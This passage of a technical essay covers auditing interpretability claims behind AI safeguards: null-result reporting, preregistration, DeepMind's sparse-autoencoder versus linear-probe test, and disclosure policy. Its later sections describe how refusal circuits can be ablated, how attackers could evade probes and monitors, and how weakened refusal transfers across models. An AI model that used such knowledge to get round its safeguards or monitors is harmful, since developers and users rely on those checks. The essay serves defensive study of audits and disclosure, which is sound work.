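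The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would have agreed 77% of the time. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, including some of the best at general tasks. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the test cannot reliably rank the models. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions.

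Agreement between researchers is an imperfect standard. It was only 53% before the discussions and the filtering, which suggests that many comparisons had no answer experts could agree on and that the final test contains relatively clear cases. This makes the models' low scores more worrying.

Judging a proposal also differs from auditing a claim. The researchers had to predict which project would be more worthwhile, whereas an auditor can check whether completed experiments included a particular control. AI models may be much better at checking for controls, especially with a detailed checklist. But an auditor needs something close to the judgement that *TASTE* tests when a claim passes every item on the checklist and its conclusion still seems too strong.

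Barez and colleagues report that current mechanistic tools bring no clear gains to AI agents that investigate other models. These tools include activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For now, AI models are best used to rerun experiments and look for missing controls, while people decide whether a claim passes. Before relying on an AI auditor, developers could give it deliberately false claims about the InterpBench networks and count how many it approves.

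### Where an audited claim enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

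An audited interpretability claim would normally support the main claim of a safety case only indirectly. Suppose the main claim is that a chat model will not give users substantial help with cyberattacks. The developer might support it with three narrower claims: the model refuses most harmful requests, a probe detects most of the harmful requests that the model does not refuse, and staff respond to the alarms in time. The evidence for the probe would include its detection rate on test conversations and the interpretability claim that it reads a signal of harmful content rather than simply responding to the model's decision to refuse.

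The detection rate shows how the probe performed on the test conversations. The interpretability claim gives a reason to expect similar performance on jailbreaks that don't exist yet. If an audit refutes the claim, the test results are still valid, but the developer needs other evidence of how the probe will handle new attacks, such as results from more adversarial testing.

The audit can also show whether two safeguards fail independently. Suppose the model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests and the probe misses 10% of them. Both safeguards would fail on 1% of harmful requests if their failures were independent, but could fail together on as many as 10% if both depend on the same direction. A safety case that multiplied the two rates would then understate the risk by up to a factor of ten.

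OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection, with separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. If a company relies on layers like these, its safety case should name the other safeguards that must stay in place when an interpretability claim passes its audit. If the developer later wants to remove one, it should have to revise the case and show that the remaining safeguards catch enough failures without it.

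## Reporting negative and null results

After a failed audit, a developer can revise the safety case only if the auditors explain how the claim failed. "We found no effect" could mean that the effect does not exist, in which case the developer might drop the safeguard. It could also mean that the test was too small to detect the effect, in which case the developer might run more trials, or that the test could never have worked, in which case the developer might redesign the experiment.

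### Five outcomes that look alike

Suppose an auditor is checking the claim that one attention head makes a model refuse harmful requests. The audit could fail to confirm the claim in five ways, which people often report in similar words.

| Outcome | Example | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No effect detected | Removing the head changes none of 14 refusals | The effect may be absent or moderate, and this test cannot tell which |
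| Effect shown to be small | Removing the head changes none of 400 refusals, and the auditor had decided beforehand that a rate below 2% would not matter | Removing this head alone has too little effect to matter for the purpose |
| Method beaten by a simpler one | An alarm that reads the head works, but an ordinary probe catches more harmful requests | The developer should use the probe, though the claim about the head may be true |
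| Failed replication | An earlier team reported a large effect, and the same test on new prompts finds almost none | The first result was a fluke or depends on conditions nobody has identified |
| Invalid test | The model was already answering these requests, so it had no refusals to lose | Nothing about the head |

A missing control is also different from a failed one. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes an experiment in which steering a Llama model along a direction for harmfulness seemed to flip 23% of its replies between complying and refusing. The experiment did not compare this direction with random ones. When Reblitz-Richardson added that control, using 100 requests and 20 random directions of the same size, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies. Random directions near the top of the range flipped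 61% or 83% of replies, depending on the steering strength. As Reblitz-Richardson says, the original result therefore failed a control, which is worse than lacking one.

### What a null result needs before it counts

A null result is informative only if the test would have detected an effect if there were one. The most direct way to check this is to run positive controls, as Quirke did for the transfer test.

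Reblitz-Richardson gives an example of a positive control that showed a test was useless. The test measured how much of a direction lies within a set of moral directions, at the point where the model OLMo-3 is about to reply. A low score for the refusal direction would have suggested that refusal has little to do with morality. But directions already known to be moral scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). Because the test couldn't distinguish known moral directions from random ones, a low score for refusal couldn't show that it lacked a moral component.

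Validity gates are conditions that a test must meet before anyone interprets its result. In another of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, the contributions of a network's parts to the refusal direction should have added up to 1, but they totaled 3.05 because the calculation left out a rescaling step that OLMo-3 applies. The gate required a total of at least 0.90, so the result passed despite the error. An upper limit of 1.10 would have caught it.

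The auditor also needs an interval, even when nothing happened in any trial. If an intervention works on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for success rates, runs from zero up to the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

After 14 trials with no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as 23%, and after 60 it could be as high as 6%. Lowering this limit to 1% takes 368 trials without a success.

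Reblitz-Richardson got a null result when trying to talk GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, out of refusing requests by inserting text into its reasoning that presented the request as harmless. None of seven refusals changed, so the model's decisions looked irreversible. But with only seven trials, the true rate could still be as high as 41%, and the model was refusing these requests so firmly that the effect of a moderate argument might not have been visible. In a later series with arguments of increasing strength, the strongest argument changed six of ten refusals, and five of ten when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test.

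Before running a test, the auditor should work out the smallest effect it could reliably detect. Suppose the auditor runs the same *n* requests with and without an intervention, and expects the outcome to change, in either direction, on a share *d* of them. The smallest effect that the test has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

$$2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

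With 100 requests and a quarter of the outcomes changing, this is 14 percentage points. Halving it to 7 points would take 400 requests.

Sometimes the calculation shows that more trials would be pointless. Reblitz-Richardson considered rerunning a Llama experiment whose interval, from −2.3 to 4.9, ruled out almost nothing. Data saved from the first run showed that no practical number of trials would help, because the model was already refusing nearly everything, which left the measurement no room to change.

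Once the results are in, the interval matters more than the planning figure. The auditor can call an effect small only if the whole interval lies within a range the auditor had already judged too small to matter. Researchers often leave out the information needed to check this. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

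### When removing a part changes nothing

An ablation can pass all of these checks and still be misleading, either because the model has a backup, as with the two heads that could each complete a surname, or because the computation is distributed. For example, if ten heads each add 1 logit to a model's preference for refusing, removing any one of them leaves a preference of 9 logits, so the model still refuses even though every head contributes.

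Measuring the preference itself, rather than counting changed answers, helps distinguish these cases. In the distributed case, the preference falls slightly with each removal, while a perfect backup keeps it at 10. To detect a backup, the auditor has to remove parts together. In Agarwal and colleagues' study of sign errors, for example, removing single layers from Qwen2.5-72B did almost nothing, but removing five together weakened the wrong sign by more than any of 40 random sets of five.

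Group ablations can also show no effect, as they did for Phi-4. An auditor who finds no effect should therefore write "removing this head alone did not change refusals" rather than "this head plays no part in refusal". The difference matters most when a developer wants to leave a component unmonitored because removing it seemed harmless.

### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

In the best-known recent negative result in the field, a simpler method outperformed SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a project testing whether SAEs help with a practical task. SAEs are hard to judge directly because nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare them with. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step towards understanding models, they should already make something possible that was difficult before, or at least come close to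 well-built alternatives.

The task was to detect harmful intent in messages to the chat model Gemma 2 9B, including kinds of attack absent from the detector's training data. The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on these attacks. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few SAE features might have to rely on relevant concepts such as danger or violence, which should generalize better to new attacks.

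The harmful training requests came from the HarmBench dataset and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and still labeled these "harmful" even if the jailbreak succeeded. They also turned harmful text into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The final test used different datasets, two jailbreaks that were not in the training data, and new harmless requests, such as repeating the text in capitals. The team used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the final test.

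The linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the final test. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features did nearly perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap with the linear probe.

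The team then trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the AUROC on the final test by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the retrained SAE. The SAEs evidently discarded some of the information the probes needed.

SAEs did help the team find flaws in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two training collections responded to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the clean-up too. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that simpler methods would probably have found the same problems.

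The researchers could not explain why the SAEs performed worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the SAEs may have missed the concepts that matter. The SAEs may also have represented accidental patterns as readily as relevant ones, so that using fewer features did not reduce the risk of relying on accidental patterns.

The team decided to give basic research on SAEs lower priority. They planned instead to compare related models and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. They stressed that the probing result alone would not have justified this change. Other groups had also recently reported disappointing results for SAEs in probing, unlearning and steering, and most successes seemed to involve narrow or contrived tasks. The team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained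 behaviour.

### The dispute over what the test showed

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied in the comments that the experiment had instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts. Even a perfect SAE, with a clear feature for every concept, might not make a sparse probe generalise better. On this view, a negative result would count against the usefulness of interpretability for this task, rather than against SAEs in particular. Marks would have preferred a test in which people read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use.

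Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, answered that a practical tool should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have accepted a result slightly below the linear probe's, but thought such a large gap meant that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Another commenter pointed out that researchers had chosen the concept and labelled the data themselves, which is ideal for a linear probe. The model might use a slightly different concept of harm. If so, a fairer test would be whether SAE features predict what the model does, such as whether it will refuse.

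Much of this disagreement goes away if the result is treated as a comparison between two methods. It is strong evidence that a developer who wants to detect harmful intent should start with a linear probe. It is much weaker evidence that SAE features fail to match the concepts the model uses, because a feature could match the model's concept closely and still fit the researchers' labels badly. Marks is right about this, but a developer choosing between the methods only needs to know which one detects harmful intent better.

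Later work has mostly supported the practical conclusion. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs identified concepts almost as well as trained ones. Google DeepMind went on to use probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues had trouble with long prompts, which shows that the near-perfect score of 2025 did not mean the problem was solved. Anthropic has continued to look for features in its newer models, which fits the DeepMind team's view that SAEs are better for exploring than for detection.

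### Preregistered predictions that failed

Preregistration means committing to the hypotheses, analysis and success criteria in a dated record before seeing the data. It prevents researchers from trying several analyses and keeping the most flattering one. It also lets readers compare the predictions with the results and see which predictions failed.

Agarwal and colleagues registered six predictions for each of the five models in their study of sign errors. They withdrew one pass mark before measuring anything, which left 29 checks. The models passed 23, narrowly missed five and clearly failed one. Four of the near misses came from Gemma, for which the researchers had registered layers 55 and 58. The held-out data later pointed to layers 58 and 60, but the researchers still scored the registered layers. They correctly predicted that steering would change almost nothing in Phi-4, and a null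 result predicted in advance is more convincing than one explained afterwards.

The total of 23 passes needs qualifying. Agarwal and colleagues added one of them, a steering test on Llama, after they had fixed their plan, and they label it exploratory. Without it, the count is 22 of 28. The pass marks also varied between models. At least 40% of Mistral's errors on determinants had to peak late in the network, compared with 80% of Phi-4's. In both Gemma and Qwen, the predicted order of plus and minus cases was reversed at some of the layers tested, but the researchers call this a near miss for Gemma and a failure for Qwen. Readers can spot these inconsistencies only because the researchers published every pass mark beside its result.

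A study can also find the opposite of its registered prediction. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) predicted that activation space in Gemma 2 2B would be more curved on planes defined by two active SAE features than on planes defined by one active and one inactive feature. Richards measured curvature by holonomy, which is how far a pair of directions rotates when carried around a small loop, and reported that the planes with two active features were 26% less curved (95% interval: 14% to 36% less).

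Richards had decided beforehand that only an increase of at least 25% would count as support, and had chosen the sample of 390 text passages to give a 90% chance of detecting one. The plan also allowed four verdicts:

- *Corroborated:* the whole interval lies above the threshold.
- *Falsified:* the whole interval lies below it.
- *Inconclusive:* the interval straddles it.
- *Undefined:* the data do not allow a fair comparison.

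The last verdict is a useful addition because it gives an invalid test its own label. Richards used it for a prediction about random planes, which differed too much in size from the other planes for a fair comparison. However, Richards used "falsified" for two different kinds of result: the reversal, and the prediction that curvature rises with the size of the activation within the plane, where the interval ran from 20% less curvature to 4% more. The second result shows only that any increase is too small to matter.

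Richards argues that a reversal is more informative than a null result because it shows that the measurement does distinguish the two kinds of plane. That is true, but the reason for the difference is still unknown. A later check found that distortion in the measuring procedure statistically accounted for about 40% of the variation in the gap. Preregistration can stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results, but it can't ensure that they are measuring the right thing.

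### A smallest detectable effect fixed in advance

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, registered how small an effect one experiment could detect. The experiment, published in September, tested whether refusal and moral judgment depend on each other in OLMo-3. Reblitz-Richardson removed one direction at a time from the output of layer 16, then gave the model 100 harmful requests and 120 multiple-choice moral questions. For refusals, the registered smallest detectable effect was 14 percentage points.

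Removing the direction for moral judgment raised the refusal rate from 62% to 74%. The 95% interval for this 12-point increase, from 6 to 19 points, excludes zero, but the increase is smaller than the registered figure, which is the effect that such a test would usually detect. Tests sometimes detect smaller effects, but they then tend to overestimate them, so this result needs repeating. Reblitz-Richardson gives both the registered figure and the interval, so readers can see that the result is borderline.

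The study's main comparison is also unresolved. Reblitz-Richardson claims that refusal in OLMo-3 draws on less of the model's moral information than moral judgment does. One direct estimate of the difference, from 42 pairs of requests, was 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39. A registered calculation had predicted that 42 pairs would be too few and about 140 would be enough. The claim therefore relies on the pattern across several other measurements, and it would be wrong to cite the direct comparison as evidence for or against it.

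Even a careful study can confuse the value it measured with its detection limit. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.10 between the refusal and judgment directions, and writes that no coupling is detectable above that value. But random directions at that point in the network are often fairly similar, so the study's threshold for detecting a coupling was about 0.46, and even a similarity of 0.3 would have been indistinguishable from chance.

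### Limits of records that researchers keep themselves

Agarwal and colleagues, Richards, and Reblitz-Richardson all kept their plans in their own code repositories. A repository preserves each version of a file, but its owner can usually set the dates, and outsiders can't confirm that nobody looked at the data before writing the plan. Agarwal and colleagues saved their held-out data together with their predictions, so the data already existed when they recorded the predictions. An independent registry can confirm the date of a plan. To rule out early looks at the data, an outside auditor could hold the test prompts until the developer has registered the plan.

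A plan can also be stricter on paper than in practice. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) studied whether a steering strength chosen in ordinary chat still works when a model acts as an agent with tools. Pinto registered a method for forecasting how the required strength would change, found that it failed on new cases, and published the failure. Pinto then reviewed the register and found that some of the registered outcomes could never have occurred, because no code in the repository could produce them, and that one registered comparison with random directions had never been run.

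An analysis tests a claim only if it can return "failed". Auditors can check this by running the complete analysis on made-up data first. It should return different verdicts for a dataset with a strong effect, one with no effect and one with a broken control.

Amendments are harder to judge. Reblitz-Richardson lists many dated amendments, over the course of which the main verdict on OLMo-3 changed twice. Reblitz-Richardson made each one before running the calculations it governed, and many corrected real errors. But Reblitz-Richardson had often seen earlier results by then, so readers should treat the amended analyses as partly exploratory until someone repeats them on new data.

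### Results that never become papers

Honest records don't help much if researchers publish only their successes. Suppose 20 teams test a steering method that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. There is a 64% chance that at least one team sees an apparent success. If that team publishes and the others don't, all the published evidence will be positive.

Karl and colleagues, in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024), argue that the field judges papers too much by how well a new method performs. They think this wastes effort and gives researchers the wrong incentives, and they call for negative results to become a normal part of the literature. In safety work, leaving negative results unpublished can do more harm than wasting effort, because a developer may deploy a safeguard that other teams have already found not to work.

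Selection also happens within papers. In 2024, Stephen Casper criticized interpretability researchers for relying on chosen examples. A few well-chosen passages can make almost any feature look convincing. They might, for example, hide the fact that the feature labelled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin". Researchers can avoid this by showing a random sample, or at least by stating how many features they inspected before choosing the ones in the paper. Critics of a method can be selective too, as Korznikov and colleagues were in their headline comparison.

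Google DeepMind's researchers published their SAE results as an informal post because they did not think the results would make a good paper. When the forum promoted the post, an accompanying note praised it for reporting negative results and for being careful about how far to change course. The post may have received this attention partly because of the team's reputation. In the discussion that Marks joined, another commenter reported finding in 2023 that linear probes classify well but that their directions are useless for steering or ablation, while simple differences between averages work for both. That result appeared only as one figure in a longer paper on another subject, and the commenter regretted not featuring it more prominently.

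Lan and colleagues propose a platform where researchers could post findings too small or too inconclusive for a paper, including negative and null results. Others could review these findings and link them to the claims they affect. An auditor checking a claim about refusal could then see, for example, that three teams had failed to reproduce it. But a failed experiment is easier to produce than a successful one, because a coding mistake is enough to cause it. The platform would soon fill with invalid tests if it accepted null results without positive controls and uncertainty intervals.

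### A reporting template

A short form can give others the information they need to interpret a null result. The one below covers one part of Reblitz-Richardson's experiment on OLMo-3, the test of whether removing the refusal direction changes the model's moral judgments.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Removing the refusal direction from the output of layer 16 changes OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's answers to moral questions |
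| Type of outcome | No effect detected |
| Sample | 120 multiple-choice questions |
| Smallest detectable effect | About 13 percentage points of accuracy |
| Result | Accuracy 74.2% before removal and 75.0% after |
| Matched control | Five random directions at the same layer, with accuracies from 73.3% to 75.0% |
| Difference from control | 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 3.3 |
| Positive control | None on this model; a related test on Llama registered a fall from 75% to 60% |
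| Gate: outputs still coherent | Passed |
| Gate: removal eliminates refusals | Failed; refusals of harmful requests rose from 62% to 78% |
| Other explanations | Other layers may carry the same information |
| Supported conclusion | This removal at this layer probably changes accuracy by no more than a few points |
| Unsupported conclusion | OLMo-3 would judge equally well if it no longer refused |
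| Data | Results for each prompt are public; any details withheld for security would be noted here |

The interval is narrow enough to suggest a small effect, but the "type of outcome" entry remains "no effect detected" because the study did not set a threshold for "small" in advance.

The failed gate matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a model without refusals can still tell right from wrong. That developer learns little from this test, because the model kept refusing. In a separate experiment, Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction by editing the model's weights. Refusals then fell from 57.5% to zero, and accuracy on 48 moral questions rose from 75% to 79%. That experiment addresses the developer's question, though 48 questions are too few to rule out a small loss of accuracy.

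## Whether publishing an audit helps attackers

The more precisely auditors describe how a safeguard fails, the more their report may help someone defeat it. For example, a company might run a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and auditors might test the claim that the probe reads a signal of harmful intent. Their report would give the layer the probe reads, the signal it actually responds to, and the kind of conversation in which it misses the most requests. The company would need these details to repair the probe, but an attacker would want them too.

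### The case for secrecy

Someone who attacks a model through a company's website has to work by trial and error. Every attempt takes time, and a failed one may trigger an alarm or get the account closed. A published list of failure conditions would let the attacker skip much of this search.

Barez and colleagues warn that a published analysis of the circuit behind refusal could help attackers with access to the model write harmful requests that don't activate the circuit. They add that if the SAE features a monitor watches become public, attackers could try to avoid them. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) also warns that knowledge of circuits could make attacks more targeted, but adds that it could help defenders in the same way. Barez and colleagues also worry that if researchers publish their techniques online, sufficiently capable models may learn to represent information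 in ways that resist analysis.

The argument that publication helps attackers is stronger for audits than for most interpretability research, because an audit often concerns a safeguard already in use, and a thorough one reports every failure. Lan and colleagues want an open platform for audits and negative results, but the five objections they answer do not include this one.

### What attackers could already do

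*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends asking whether information merely documents a weakness or makes it materially easier to exploit. Some audits only document a weakness. For example, the audit of the refusal direction by He and colleagues gave attackers very little, because it confirmed a finding that had been public for two years. An audit of an unpublished probe is riskier, because outsiders may not know that the probe exists.

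The risk also depends on the attacker's access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can study its activations, change its weights and run it without a monitor. A list of components saves this attacker work but rarely makes a new attack possible. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on strengthening refusal by editing a small part of a model, acknowledges that someone with its files could bypass the model's safety training with "substantially less compute" than retraining the model.

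An attacker who can only send messages to a hosted model can't alter an attention head, so a list of components is much less useful to them. Failure conditions are more useful, because the attacker can try them by sending messages. Even then, the audit may not be decisive, because attackers who adapt to a defence can make progress without an auditor's help, as Google DeepMind found with its Gemini probes.

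Some findings also carry over between models. *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (2026) describes a way to transfer weakened refusal from one model family to another, so a detailed analysis of one open model could help attackers with others. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues point out in *FLARE-AI* (2026) that some flaws affect many general-purpose AI systems. A failure condition that auditors find in one hosted model might therefore also work on a competitor's model.

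It is unclear how much effort an audit report would save attackers. A developer could measure this by asking two teams of testers to attack the same safeguard, giving the report to only one team, and comparing how many attempts each team needed.

### How researchers justify publishing

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) surveyed security research on language technology. Most papers in its sample did not mention misuse, and none discussed dual use, the possibility that the same work can serve both attackers and defenders. Several recent interpretability papers do discuss dual use, but they differ in how much they argue for their claims rather than simply assert them.

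Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, identified small sets of neurons whose removal cut refusals of harmful requests by 36% to 98% in eight chat models. They plan to release their code. They assert that the scientific value outweighs the risk, and offer the argument that similar findings are emerging elsewhere. If attackers can get the same information from other papers, this one helps them less. However, the main advantage the paper claims for its method is that it keeps the model's output coherent, which an earlier steering method often failed to do. If the method is better, attackers benefit from the improvement too.

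*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calls exposing such weaknesses a "prerequisite" for robust systems. Its impact statement gives no evidence for this, but its experiments provide some. Removing the safety circuit identified in Llama 3.1 8B raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. Knowing the circuit also helped with defence. Leaving it unchanged while training a model to be more helpful kept about 94% of responses to a set of harmful requests harmless, compared with 89.3% under a standard training method. Retraining about 1% of the parameters removed a planted backdoor, although standard retraining removed it about as well. The benefit to defenders was fairly modest, and the paper does not weigh it against the benefit to attackers.

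*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* rejects "security by obscurity", or relying on attackers not to know how a system works. Cryptographers can publish their designs because only the key has to stay secret, but a learned safeguard has no key that a developer can change after a leak. Rejecting obscurity is a good reason to build safeguards that still work when attackers understand them, and Barez and colleagues recommend testing against adversaries who know the safeguards fully. It is a weaker reason to publish the flaws of a safeguard that has failed such a test and is still in use.

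Other researchers publish their results but withhold some material. Quirke acknowledges that better ways to locate and alter parts of a model could help people manipulate it, and so reports aggregate diagnostics on simple questions and releases no harmful prompts. These precautions were easy to take in a study of arithmetic and dates. Quirke's tables also identify individual attention heads, which would matter much more in an audit of refusal. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) is a harder case. It reports that reasoning models often settle early on whether to refuse, and acknowledges that this finding could inform new jailbreaks. It presents aggregate measurements and releases no attack data, procedures or model checkpoints.

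*C-ΔΘ* has the most carefully reasoned release plan of these papers. It identifies who could misuse which files, promises to release the training code and the models with strengthened refusal, and by default withholds the components that would most speed up an attack. But it also says its edits are "fully auditable from the released artifacts", including which components changed and by how much. An attacker would want that information, and withholding it would prevent outsiders from doing the audit. Withholding it may also achieve little, because people with the code might be able to recreate what is missing. Researchers should check what their files reveal in combination before publishing them.

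*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a paper from outside interpretability, measures how easily people can manipulate the sources that AI search engines cite. It makes a fuller case for publishing by giving three reasons: companies already sell such manipulation, defenders need the measurements more than manipulators do, and secrecy would leave policymakers unable to judge the problem. The paper supports the first reason with evidence from the market, and it withholds the tools that would make misuse easier. Readers can dispute each of these reasons much more easily than a general statement that the benefits outweigh the risks.

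Barez and colleagues want researchers to weigh the potential harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviours, to withhold them "when warranted", and to work with developers on repairs before describing failures in deployed models. They say this is not an argument against open research, because openness allows independent scrutiny and replication and exposes hidden failures. Their approach is sensible for general methods, but it gives an auditor less guidance about a particular safeguard already in use, because they do not say when withholding is warranted.

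### Lessons from software flaws

Software security has a well-established compromise called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately, gives them time to write a patch, and publishes the details once the patch is ready or a deadline passes. Without the deadline, maintainers could leave the flaw unfixed indefinitely while users remained unaware of it.

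AI has made this arrangement harder to sustain, because a long period of secrecy protects users less if attackers with AI tools are likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how quickly people discover and exploit flaws. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

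Shorter disclosure deadlines do not help maintainers work faster. Suppose a team receives 15 reports a week and can repair 10, in order of arrival. A report that arrives in week *t* waits about *t*/2 weeks. With a 90-day deadline, flaws reported after about week 26 become public before the team repairs them. With a 30-day deadline, this happens after about week nine. The team would have to repair the most dangerous flaws first, and some of the others would still become public before they were repaired.

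In *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, Zorz (2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for flaws that AI finds, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) argues that disclosure still needs a process based on human judgement and trust, despite the speed of AI. Auditors could similarly let developers advise on who needs an early warning, since developers often know who uses their work. But auditors should not let the developer decide alone whether the public ever hears of a failure.

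Even a vague early warning may help attackers if it leaks. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a blogger who used AI agents to find an exploit before the public patch was available, "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Similarly, announcing only that a safeguard has failed its audit could prompt attackers to look for the reason. The danger is greatest for open-weight models, because attackers can search them for flaws on their own machines. Attackers of a hosted model have to send it messages, and the company can watch for a sudden increase in suspicious ones.

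### Where the comparison breaks down

A software patch may change a few lines of code, and maintainers can test whether the flaw is gone. A model learns to refuse through training, so repairing refusal may require more training, which could introduce new problems. The old audit would not cover the retrained model. If no repair is available, a publication deadline puts pressure on developers, but users still have no fix to install.

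This difficulty applies more to mechanisms inside the model than to monitors attached to it. A probe like Reflection AI's is separate from the model it monitors, so the developer can retrain the probe without changing the model. The developer could also send the affected conversations to a slower classifier while repairing the probe. Auditors should therefore ask how long the specific safeguard would take to repair before choosing a deadline, rather than copy one from software.

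Open-weight models are harder to repair because, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* notes, nobody can patch them centrally. The developer can release a better version, but people who downloaded the old one may keep using it.

Auditors may also not know whom to tell. Flawed software usually has an identifiable maintainer, but several companies may have built safeguards on the same published claim. Longpre and colleagues reviewed 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Eight of the systems coordinate with other organisations in some way, nine allow public disclosure and only three accept anonymous reports. Recipients do not share reports with others by default, so someone who finds a flaw common to many models has to contact each developer separately. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about the existing channels.

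Their proposed system, FLARE-AI, lets a person send one form to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. It defines a flaw broadly, as conditions that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A probe that misses attacks would qualify. A wrong explanation of a probe that still works might not, even though it could mislead the next developer who relies on it. Longpre and colleagues also found that most reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave further details to open-ended fields. A report on an interpretability claim would need at least the exact model version, the layer and the version of any probe or SAE.

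### What secrecy costs other developers

If auditors keep a failure secret, other developers may continue to rely on the same faulty claim. Suppose the company in the invented example published its probe design and four other developers copied it. Each of the five has a 10% chance of a serious incident over the next three months. Publishing the failure raises that chance to 15% for any developer that has not repaired its probe, while a repair lowers it to 4%.

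| What the auditors do | Developers that repair in time | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 0 of 5 | 0.50 |
| Publish at once | 2 of 5 | 0.53 |
| Publish at once | 3 of 5 | 0.42 |
| Warn all five privately | 3 of 5 | 0.32 |

Immediate publication is better than silence only if enough developers respond. If *p*<sub>secret</sub>, *p*<sub>public</sub> and *p*<sub>repaired</sub> are the three risks, the share that repairs in time must exceed

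$$\frac{p_{\text{public}} - p_{\text{secret}}}{p_{\text{public}} - p_{\text{repaired}}}$$

which is 5/11, or about 45%, in this example. Private warnings do better than either alternative here, provided that they don't leak and the auditors know whom to warn. They miss any developer that copied the design without telling anyone. Some developers may also ignore a warning that they know will stay private, so the auditors still need a date for publication.

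### Matching the contents to a form of release

Auditors can decide separately for each part of an audit report whether to publish it in full immediately, delay it, restrict it to vetted readers or withhold it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* suggests that public reports can include aggregate results, system versions, broad categories of attack, scoring methods, uncertainty and sanitised examples. For other details, it bases the decision on how severe the weakness is, how easily it transfers or scales, and whether developers can patch it.

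| Part of the report | What an attacker could learn | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Whether the safeguard has a known weakness | Publish on a date fixed before the audit |
| Method | How auditors test this kind of safeguard | Publish in full |
| Aggregate numbers | How often the safeguard fails | Publish with the verdict |
| Failure conditions | Where to concentrate attempts, especially on a hosted model | Tell affected developers at once; publish in general terms after a repair or deadline |
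| Exact components | Which parts to study or alter, especially in an open-weight model | Restrict to vetted readers, unless already public |
| Working code | How to rerun the checks or, in some cases, defeat the safeguard | Publish code that only runs checks; withhold code that defeats a live safeguard |

The verdict needs a fixed publication date. If auditors published every pass immediately and delayed every failure, readers would soon learn to interpret a missing verdict as a failure.

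Restricting a section to vetted readers lets independent experts check the evidence, but someone has to choose the readers. Lan and colleagues suggest verifying experts on their platform so that users can filter comments by expertise. The same verification could control access to restricted sections, though developers should not be able to exclude their critics. If auditors withhold a section from everyone, they can publish its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. If they release the section later, readers can use the hash to confirm that nobody has altered it.

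### The invented audit from start to finish

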